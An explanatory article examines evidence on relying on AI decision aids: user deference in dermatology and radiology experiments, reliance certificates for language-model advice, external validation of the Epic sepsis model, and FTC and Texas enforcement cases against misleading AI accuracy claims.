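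In the experiment with laypeople, 623 participants decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, which is a dangerous skin cancer. An AI gave the correct answer for ten and a wrong answer for two. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret images.

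The last column below applies the break-even formula to the results.

| What people saw with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | 61% |

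Compared with a bare prediction, the written explanation increased both the gain and the loss by about half. The break-even rate barely changed, which suggests that explanations made people follow the AI more without helping them tell its good answers from its bad ones. All four formats helped on average, because the AI was right 83% of the time. The written explanation had the highest average gain, 7.7 points, but the overall differences between formats were not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, the written explanation did more harm than the bare prediction, and that difference was statistically significant.

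These averages give equal weight to missed cancers and false alarms. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Half the photographs showed melanomas and overall accuracy rose by 6 points, so accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about 1 point.

The explanations persuaded people because GPT-4V wrote a rationale for whatever the classifier had predicted, even when the prediction was wrong. When the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, for example, the explanation pointed to its asymmetry, which a layperson could see and had no reason to discount. Xu and colleagues found that laypeople trusted written explanations more than images such as heat maps, especially when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article for MIT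 News, Zewe adds that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The researchers' instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, and newer models may explain predictions differently.

### Were the physicians resistant?

The 153 primary care physicians in the study had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, without a list of options. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time unaided, and their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the AI. The AI's wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them.

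That conclusion may be too generous. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose, and a physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis follows bad advice without lowering her score. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses would be a better test.

The researchers also gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This is better evidence that experience matters. But Xu and colleagues classed participants as "deferential" if they answered wrongly in every case the AI got wrong, and a weak diagnostician could do that without deferring to the AI. This definition partly explains why deferential participants had performed worse on their own.

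When physicians saw the AI's prediction and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI, Xu describes this as a weak point in the physicians' resistance. However, seeing the AI's output first did not change participants' final accuracy overall. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first may prevent some deference, but the experiment does not show that it produces more correct diagnoses.

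### Advice without an accuracy figure

Researchers can measure a melanoma classifier's accuracy because a laboratory can establish whether a mole was cancerous. People also ask language models questions for which accuracy can't be measured, such as whether a clinic should open on Saturdays or stay open later on weekdays. A model's accuracy at diagnosis would reveal little about the quality of such advice.

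The model's stated confidence is a tempting substitute, but models are often overconfident. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, point out that a model may express high confidence and then reverse its recommendation when somebody rephrases the question. They propose a "reliance certificate" for choices between two options. An automated program puts the question to the model many times, in four kinds of test:

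- It repeats the original question, to see whether the model keeps giving the same recommendation.
- It changes things that should not matter, such as the order of the options.
- It adds reasonable details, for example that most of the clinic's patients are retired.
- It moves to a broader or related situation, such as a dental practice.

A recommendation that changes under repetition or rewording gets no warrant, meaning that users have no good basis for relying on it. Its warrant is conditional if it changes only when details are added, basic if it stays the same with added details but changes in related situations, and strong if it stays the same in all these tests. The conditional grade may be the most useful in practice, because a manager who learns that the recommendation changes for retired patients knows to check whether a patient is retired before acting.

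Vardi and Sedoc had no correct answers to compare against, so they looked for other signs that the certificate works. Experts chose or checked 40 questions that should receive different grades. In all six models tested, the average grade never fell as the experts' grade rose, and the expected trend was statistically supported in five. On a separate set of 100 questions, people agreed more with each other about recommendations with higher grades. This held for all seven models tested and was statistically significant for six. The grades also contained information that the models' stated confidence did not.

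The certificate does not measure correctness. A model consistently biased against one kind of job applicant could pass all four tests. Agreement among people is not proof of correctness either, because they may share the bias. The wrong classification in the sensitivity experiments was also perfectly stable, and only the patients' outcomes could show that it was wrong. A low grade is therefore a good reason to distrust a recommendation, but a high grade removes only one reason for doubt. Vardi and Sedoc validated the grades but not their effect on users, so a "strong" grade might persuade people whether or not the recommendation is correct, as a fluent explanation does.

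Users without such a certificate can partly make up for it by testing the model on similar questions whose answers they know, recording how its earlier advice turned out, or asking someone who has not seen its answer. Each check helps only to the extent that the test questions, past cases or second adviser suit the new decision.

### When people overrule the algorithm

The Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had the opposite result from the X-ray study. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The score came from either a machine-learning algorithm or consultants, and in both cases participants read that it was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation,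 so participants had to choose which source to follow.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The source of the score made no significant difference to the citizens' decisions. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow a score from the algorithm than one from the consultants, but they took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and officials had wrongly accused thousands of families. About a third of the civil servants mentioned the case. The difference was not significant among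 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no general automation bias. By their test, there was none in the X-ray study either, since physicians followed the AI and Dr. Johnson about equally. But when other evidence contradicted the advice, the physicians still followed it at least half the time, while the Dutch participants did so about one time in ten.

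Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. Anybody can understand a negative remark from a personnel officer, but the evidence against a wrong diagnosis had to be found in an X-ray. The physicians also received a complete diagnosis to accept or reject, while the school board had two competing opinions side by side.

The Dutch participants, who were not persuaded by the claim of 95% accuracy, may also have been wrong to overrule the score. The experiment cannot show whether they were, because the teachers were invented, which left no correct choice to compare against, and participants had no accuracy figure for the personnel officer. If the 95% figure was true and the officer was less reliable, following the score would have been the better choice.

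Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether people are more likely to follow advice that matches a stereotype. In the second group of citizens, 12.3% followed a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name and 8.6% when she had a typically Dutch one. The evidence is weak (p = 0.08 in a two-sided test), and the civil servants showed the opposite pattern after the scandal, with 5.0% following the low score for the Moroccan-sounding name and 8.3% for the Dutch one. The bias among the citizens was no stronger for the algorithm than for the consultants.

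### Does experience make doctors more careful?

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. In four of the five studies that compared attitudes, experts trusted AI less than non-experts or found it less helpful. Findings on behaviour were less consistent, with experts following AI advice less often in five studies and no clear relationship between expertise and reliance in another five. Two studies, including the X-ray experiment, found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

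Jackson and colleagues consider this caution broadly appropriate, because experts usually have less to gain from a tool. But they also conclude that clinicians of every level may fail to recognise wrong advice, which lowered clinicians' performance in most of the studies that measured its effect.

The review also gives some support to the dermatology results. Of 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong. One study found that sharing a tool's performance figures increased clinicians' trust.

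Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics, and only one tracked how decisions changed over time. Almost all the evidence therefore comes from people who used a tool briefly and knew they were in a study. Hospital staff may use the same tool for years, with colleagues to consult and patients waiting, and may never learn which of its alerts were wrong.

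## Validation by outsiders: the Epic sepsis model

Hospital staff have worked for years with an alert for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have sepsis. Treatment works best early, when doctors often cannot tell whether a patient has it. Epic Systems built a sepsis prediction model into its records software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which was easy to add to a system their staff already knew.

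Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. In its information sheet, Epic reported an AUC, the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis above one without, of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's health system had a licence for the model, although nobody had independently validated it.

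### The Michigan test

Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019 and published the results in 2021. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and Michigan's threshold for an alert was 6. The researchers left out scores from after the onset of sepsis, when a warning comes too late.

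| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's range. The model would have raised an alert for 18% of all patients, yet it missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight of them to find one case.

Other ways of counting give higher numbers. Healthcare Innovation reports the researchers' figure of 15 patients per case if the system alerts only once, when a patient's score first passes the threshold. The figure rises to 109 if staff re-examine patients at every alert, looking for sepsis that will develop within four hours. People can easily leave out these conditions when they repeat the figures. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, lists about 109 alerts per true case in a table that omits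 the four-hour limit. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* misinterpreted the AUC to mean that the model identifies people at risk of sepsis 63% of the time, when it had identified 33% of them.

### Epic's reply

Epic told TechTarget that the model is meant to find patients whom doctors might otherwise miss, and that, based on the study's own numbers, it would probably have caught 183 of them. These patients had an alert and had not received antibiotics in time. Catching them is a real potential benefit, but they make up one in every 38 patients with an alert. The model also missed about 680 other patients who did not receive timely antibiotics.

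The company also objected that the researchers had chosen a threshold that produces many false alarms. But the hospital itself used that threshold, 6, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

Another objection was that the researchers had skipped the fine-tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. The objection would matter more if tuning could have improved how the model ranks patients. The weights in this first version were fixed, so a hospital could adjust the threshold and its staff's routines but presumably not the ranking.

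Epic added that customers could see the full formula, along with accuracy figures on a website for users. A hospital can use the formula to check what goes into a score, but it still needs its own patients' outcomes to find out how well the score predicts sepsis.

Epic's best argument was that researchers had linked the system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths among 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina. A before-and-after comparison at one centre, published in 2023, looked at patients with a raised score who had not yet received suitable antibiotics. Deaths in this group fell from 24.3% to 15.9% once the hospital used the model. An alert with a poor AUC can still help if it makes staff more watchful, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the alert's effect from other changes in care over the same period.

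### Different definitions of sepsis

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says that the two sides defined sepsis differently; he does not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic counted patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis, and billing practices vary. It also timed the onset by the doctor's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when doctors would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies.

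The AUC a developer can truthfully report can vary substantially with the definition of sepsis, even for the same model and patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. They used three established definitions that require different evidence of infection and organ damage. The AUC was 0.94 with the definition used for a national quality measure, 0.89 with the one most common in research and 0.85 with the one for public health surveillance.

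### Predictors that reflect treatment

The first version of the model counted antibiotics among its signs of sepsis. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score, which passes the alert threshold at 10:15. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A test that includes every score before 11:00 counts this as a 45-minute warning, even though the doctor acted before the alert.

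Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters by varying only which scores they included from 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. For the last row of the table, they included scores only up to the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since any of these orders suggests that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

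| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before that point and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the definition of sepsis, so most of the model's apparent accuracy came from patients whom doctors already suspected of having it. As University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains, this kind of data can make a model very accurate but may enter the records too late to help anyone.

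Part of the last drop occurs because prediction is harder early in a stay, when a patient's records contain less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the comparison is fair, the harder task explains about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, and that model's dependence on doctors' actions explains the rest.

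### Different patients, and overfitting

The AUC measures how often the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, so it depends on who else is in the hospital. A patient with sepsis is easier to rank above someone with a sprained ankle than above someone with a fever after cancer surgery. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. With the research definition, the AUC was 0.89 for all encounters but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, among nine hospitals that used the first version, the model did worse where there were more cases of sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Differences in the mix of patients would also help explain this pattern.

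*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version of the model on 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston, whose patients were mostly Hispanic or Black and relatively poor. Only 14.7% of sepsis cases came within six hours after an alert, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The researchers think the model performed worse because their patients probably differed from those in Epic's data, but they did not test this. They also used a different definition of sepsis, and the alert was live, so it may have prompted some of the orders that made a patient count as a case.

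Overfitting to chance patterns was probably a minor reason for the model's drop at external validation, though it is a standard one. Epic had hundreds of thousands of encounters and used a form of regression that limits overfitting by shrinking the weights of weak predictors. The model could still have learned habits particular to its three health systems, such as when doctors there order a lactate test. Those patterns are real, so more records from the same hospitals would not have removed them.

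### What "validated" leaves out

After the Michigan studies, someone could accurately have described version 1 as "externally validated on 77,582 hospitalisations, AUC 0.87", even though the same researchers also found an AUC of 0.47 in the same records. A useful statement would say that University of Michigan researchers tested version 1 on patients from 2018 to 2020 and found that it could not identify sepsis before doctors began to act.

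The date and version matter because Epic released a redesigned model in 2022. By August 2025, the company reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it and more than 100 still used the original. Hospital staff who read about a good result for "the Epic sepsis model" therefore have to check which version their hospital runs.

### The second version

Wong and Singh also took part in the largest test of the new model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Each system had first tuned the model to its own past patients. Epic employees had told the researchers in a video meeting that the AUC was 0.83 to 0.86 in the company's own tests.

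| Health system | AUC | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Score that catches 60% of cases | Patients above that score who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 39% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 44% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 72% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 60% | 35 | 20% |

This time the results supported the developer's figures. The new version outperformed the old one at every site, although the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and so matched Epic's original claim at one or more sites. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors' first relevant order. Dutta and colleagues' results were less consistent. With the research definition, ignoring scores after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics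 did not lower the AUC, but ignoring scores after the first lactate test lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75.

Despite the model's good AUC, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The best threshold also varied so much between hospitals that one like Michigan's would catch fewer than 60% of cases if it used Emory's threshold. Even that figure overstates the model's performance, because it excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. The researchers excluded them on Epic's advice, since the model is unreliable in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would catch about 42% of the total.

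Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, questioned the usual way of evaluating such models. They tested the Epic model's second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. When they used only each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they judged the predictions hour by hour, as staff experience them.

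The first method makes the model look more accurate than it is because it ignores false alarms that sepsis patients set off long before they fell ill. Patients without sepsis also have much shorter stays, so the model has fewer chances to raise false alarms about them. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, which greatly reduces the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones.

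The model could not get credit in any of these studies for detecting sepsis that doctors missed altogether, because the research definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues also did not measure whether the second version saves lives.

### What clinicians ask for

In interview studies from 2026, clinicians asked for much of the information that Epic's customers had lacked. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore that had begun using AI to sort chest X-rays for *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*. One wanted the AI to meet the same standards as any other medical test, asking, "what’s the sensitivity, what’s the specificity, what’s the gold standard". The gold standard, or reference standard, is the method used to decide who really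 has the condition. Another doctor felt reassured after a briefing on the tool's high sensitivity. The clinic's endorsement, colleagues' good experiences and knowing that a radiologist would still read every X-ray also built trust.

*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 health professionals would trust AI only if it was validated in local patients, was transparent, and had institutional backing and clear responsibility for mistakes. *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* (Rainey, McFadden and Gill, 2026) reports interviews with six clinicians and seven members of the public in Northern Ireland, which had not yet adopted such tools for lung cancer. Both groups wanted robust quality assurance.

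These are small groups of volunteers, and some were discussing tools they had never used. What they say they need may also differ from what influences them, since a description that included validation did not detectably change family doctors' estimates in the cancer calculator experiment. Still, the Singapore doctor asked good questions. A hospital that had asked Epic for its reference standard would have learned about the billing codes. It would also have needed to ask whether the sensitivity figure included alerts that came after treatment had begun.

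### Can every hospital validate its own tools?

Wong and colleagues urge hospitals to test the model locally, but note that many introduce such tools without doing so. For a thorough test, staff at Mass General Brigham matched the model's inputs to their own records and trained it on about 250,000 past encounters. They then ran it for more than five months, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians, and wrote database queries to identify sepsis under each definition. They also checked a random sample of 35 patient records.

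Small hospitals have too few sepsis cases to measure a model's performance precisely in a short time. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, small hospitals that mostly serve rural areas. Together they had 11,215 encounters during the test but only 102 sepsis cases under the research definition. If a model catches 60% of 102 cases, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 10 percentage points. To narrow that to 5 points, one such hospital would need about 370 cases, which would take more than three years at that rate, and Epic might have released another version by then.

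False alarms are much easier to measure, because almost every patient counts toward the estimate. One of these hospitals sees about 1,000 patients a month, enough to estimate the false-alarm rate to within about 3 points. A small hospital could run the model silently for a month to learn how many alerts its staff would face. To estimate the share of cases caught, it could use results from hospitals with similar patients or pool its own results with theirs. Wong and colleagues combined results from four health systems without sharing patient data, so privacy need not prevent pooling.

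Local validation also needs repeating. Before the Singapore clinic began using its X-ray tool, researchers lowered the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 so it would miss fewer abnormal images. It then caught 93.2% of abnormal X-rays and correctly cleared 71.7% of normal ones. In use, it flagged 70% of 587 X-rays, and doctors complained that it flagged them too readily. If the earlier figures still held, about 64% of those X-rays would have been abnormal, compared with about half in the validation. Either the clinic's patients had changed or the tool was raising false alarms more often than in the validation, and only a comparison with the radiologists' reports could show which.

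## False and misleading claims: three enforcement cases

A hospital can check a tool against its own patients' outcomes, but most customers have little more than the seller's description. US consumer law is meant to prevent false or misleading descriptions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce it, and since 2024 they have challenged companies' claims about training data, accuracy and error rates.

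### The legal test

The FTC's test for deception comes from a 1983 policy statement, which the law firm Spencer Fane still cited in July 2026 as the source of the test. Under that statement, the FTC (1983) treats a claim or an omission as deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to mislead customers, whether or not it has actually misled anyone.
- Those customers are interpreting it reasonably. If the seller addresses a particular group, such as doctors, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
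- It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what customers buy or do.

A claim can also be deceptive because the seller has no good evidence for it. Advertising a tool as "95% accurate" implies that somebody has measured its accuracy. If nobody has, the advertisement misleads customers about the evidence, even if the figure later turns out to be right. The FTC can therefore win a case without testing the tool itself.

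Proving materiality is usually easy. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, reasoning that companies advertise what they think customers care about. It also takes customers' preferences as given, so it need not show that the advertised feature would have improved the product. The FTC allows obvious exaggeration that nobody takes seriously.

The FTC is more reluctant to act when a product is cheap, easy to judge and bought often, because a seller who wants repeat customers has little reason to lie. Decision aids are usually the opposite. A family doctor cannot tell from a few patients whether a cancer calculator works, so a false description could go unnoticed for years.

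### IntelliVision: a hundred thousand people and "millions of faces"

IntelliVision Technologies, a Californian company, sold facial recognition software to manufacturers. One home security system used it to let people in by scanning their faces. From late 2018 to early 2024, the company's website made claims such as "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". The evidence in the table comes from the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, which the agency announced in December 2024.

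| Claim | Evidence, according to the FTC |
|---|---|
| Trained on millions of faces | Images of about 100,000 people, plus variants of those images that software had created |
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Outside the top 100 algorithms on one measure in government tests, as of December 2023 |
| Zero gender or racial bias | Error rates that differed by sex and region of birth |
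| A photo or video cannot fool the system | Too little testing to support such an unqualified claim |

"Millions" means at least two million, so the claim exaggerated the number of people at least twentyfold. It is normal to train such software on variants of an image, for example with different lighting. The variants can help the software recognise the same person in a dark hallway, but they add no new people to the training data.

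People in the sentencing survey by Waggoner and colleagues favoured algorithms trained on 500,000 court records but not those trained on 100,000. This suggests that the true number of faces would have impressed buyers less than the exaggerated one.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the government tests, and IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to it in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The table shows the false non-match rate, the share of comparisons in which software fails to recognise that two images show the same person. A rank outside the top 100 contradicts "one of the highest accuracy rates", but a buyer cannot tell from the rank how often the software fails, since the leading algorithms may differ very little.

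The bias claim raised a harder problem, because people disagree about what bias is. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, supported the case but declined to define the word. In his statement in the Federal Register's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), he noted that bias could mean unequal error rates, but also the developers' intentions or their lack of care. IntelliVision had not specified a meaning, so in his view it needed evidence for every reasonable one. By the same reasoning, a company that calls its tool "validated" without explanation would need evidence for every meaning a reasonable customer might give the word, perhaps including a test by outsiders.

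IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The order, which the FTC made final in January 2025, lasts 20 years. It prohibits the company from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias without reliable testing to support them. The company must also record how many images each test used and how many different people were in them.

### Workado: 98% accurate on the wrong kind of text

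Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, sold a tool that classified text as written by a person or an AI system. The company claimed on its website that the tool was 98%, or sometimes 98.3%, accurate and that it was trained on "blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more". For about a year, unlimited use cost $49 a month. The customers were mainly marketers, students and other writers, many of whom wanted to know whether their own AI-assisted text would pass as human.

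Two students in Norway, Sivesind and Winje, built the model behind Workado's tool for a bachelor's thesis and put it online for anyone to use. On their project page, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, they report training this type of detector on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They called it an "academic" detector and made separate ones for Wikipedia text. They also published results less flattering than the one for academic text. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the FTC alleged that the company had used the students' result for academic text and never tested the tool on the kind of text its customers submitted.

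| Test by the model's developers | Result |
|---|---|
| Research abstracts: all texts classified correctly | about 98% |
| Non-academic text: all texts classified correctly, best result | 74.5% |
| Non-academic text: AI-written texts detected | 53.2% |

News reports focused on the lowest figure, and the FTC encouraged this. Its press release gave 53% as "the accuracy rate" on general text, but the complaint used that figure only for the share of AI-written texts that the model detected. The press release also described the testing as independent. The students were independent of Workado, but they were testing their own model, so for users' purposes it was a developers' test.

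The difference between the two percentages matters because the FTC compared the tool with a coin toss, which would correctly flag half of all AI-written texts but also wrongly flag half of the human ones. Suppose that both figures come from the non-academic test and that half the texts in it were AI-written. To be right 74.5% of the time overall while catching 53.2% of the AI-written texts, the model must have been right about 95.8% of the human ones. It would therefore have wrongly flagged about 4% of the human texts, far fewer than a coin toss would.

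Under the same assumption, the false-alarm rate on research abstracts would be about 3%, and most of the lost accuracy on ordinary text would come from AI-written passages that the model no longer recognised. A marketer who saw no red highlighting would have learned little, because the tool missed nearly half of ordinary AI-written texts. If 10% of a class's essays were AI-written, about four in ten accusations a teacher made using the tool would be false.

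The advertisement still overstated the model's accuracy, since 74.5% is far below 98%. Workado also advertised that the model could detect text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although it was trained only on text from ChatGPT.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's order. The agency announced the settlement in April 2025 and finalized it that August. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. It must describe that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. It had to email customers about the settlement. This order also lasts 20 years.

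### Pieces Technologies: one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or one in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that an AI system has made up or got wrong. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software.

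In September 2024 Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement under the state's law on deceptive trade practices. His office had found that the company's claims "were likely inaccurate", as quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. The office published no error rate of its own, so the case is weaker evidence of a false claim than the other two.

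Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and maintains that it reported its hallucination rate accurately. It also objected to the attorney general's press release for mentioning safety, which the agreement does not. The company says the dispute was only about how it reported hallucinations under a system that grades them by severity, and that the industry has no standard system for doing so.

The lack of a standard is a fair point, but it makes the advertised figure harder to interpret. Suppose 100,000 summaries contain 1,000 errors and reviewers grade one of those errors as severe. A claimed severe hallucination rate of one in 100,000 would then be accurate, even though about one summary in 100 contains an error. A hospital would need to know who graded the errors and what counted as severe.

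The company's earlier figures were much higher. Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a rate of severe hallucinations of less than 0.1% in its first million summaries. Its headline points gave the rate as "<.001", without a percent sign. As a fraction, .001 equals 0.1%, but adding a percent sign makes the rate 100 times lower. The later claim may also reflect a real improvement, since the chief executive said in 2023 that the error rate was falling quickly and would soon be below one in a million.

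By the time of the settlement, the software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rates are per summary, up to 5,400 of these could contain a severe hallucination at a rate of 0.1%, compared with 54 at a rate of one in 100,000.

Such a low rate is also hard to prove. To be 95% confident that fewer than one summary in 100,000 has a severe error, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours. A company could count the errors that doctors report in ordinary use, but this would miss the ones they don't notice, which are the most dangerous.

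Under the agreement, Pieces must clearly explain what any advertised accuracy measure means and how it calculated the figure. It must also tell customers what kinds of data it used for training and any limitations and risks it knows of. The agreement lasts five years, and the company can ask the attorney general to end it after one.

### What changed in 2026

The three companies paid no penalties, which limits how much the cases can deter others. A seller that has already profited from a false claim for years loses little if it is only ordered to stop making the claim.

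More recent cases can involve larger payments. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. It had accused them of deceiving customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

The FTC has also proposed a broader use of its deception powers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered it to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) published a draft policy statement in July 2026 and took comments until the end of that month. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, earlier cases mostly concerned false claims about what an AI system could do. Under the proposal, a company could also break the law by steering its system's answers towards undisclosed ideological or other goals, if users would expect accurate and objective answers. This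 would apply even if the company was following a state law.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) has urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. EFF argues that the proposal would make the FTC the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, violating the constitutional right to free speech, and that the FTC has no authority to override state laws in this way. It also fears that officials could use such vague rules to informally pressure AI companies. The privacy group EPIC (2026), which has no connection to the makers of the sepsis model, objects that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a consumer protection law. The dispute is about the content of AI systems' answers, and the proposal would not change the older requirement to have evidence for a stated accuracy figure.

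Texas has been interpreting its own law more broadly. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, report that the attorney general claims the power to pursue a deceptive statement even if no consumer relied on it or suffered harm. Any public statement that differs from what a company does, even an old or obscure one, could therefore lead to a case. The FTC doesn't need to prove actual harm either, but it must show that the claim was likely to affect customers' choices.

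### How a true statement can mislead

The main claims in these cases were allegedly false or unsupported. US law also covers sellers who mislead customers without stating anything false. In its 1983 statement, the FTC described an advertisement in which Litton Industries, a maker of microwave ovens, cited a survey of independent service technicians. The small print disclosed that the survey covered only agencies that Litton had authorised. The FTC ruled that the small print did not correct the impression given by the headline, because many readers read only the headline.

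Descriptions of decision aids can mislead in at least six similar ways. The examples below are invented, except for the figures for research abstracts and other text, which come from the Workado case.

| True statement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "Catches 99% of AI-written essays" | It also flags 40% of essays by humans. Among 1,000 essays, of which 100 are AI-written, it correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags 360. |
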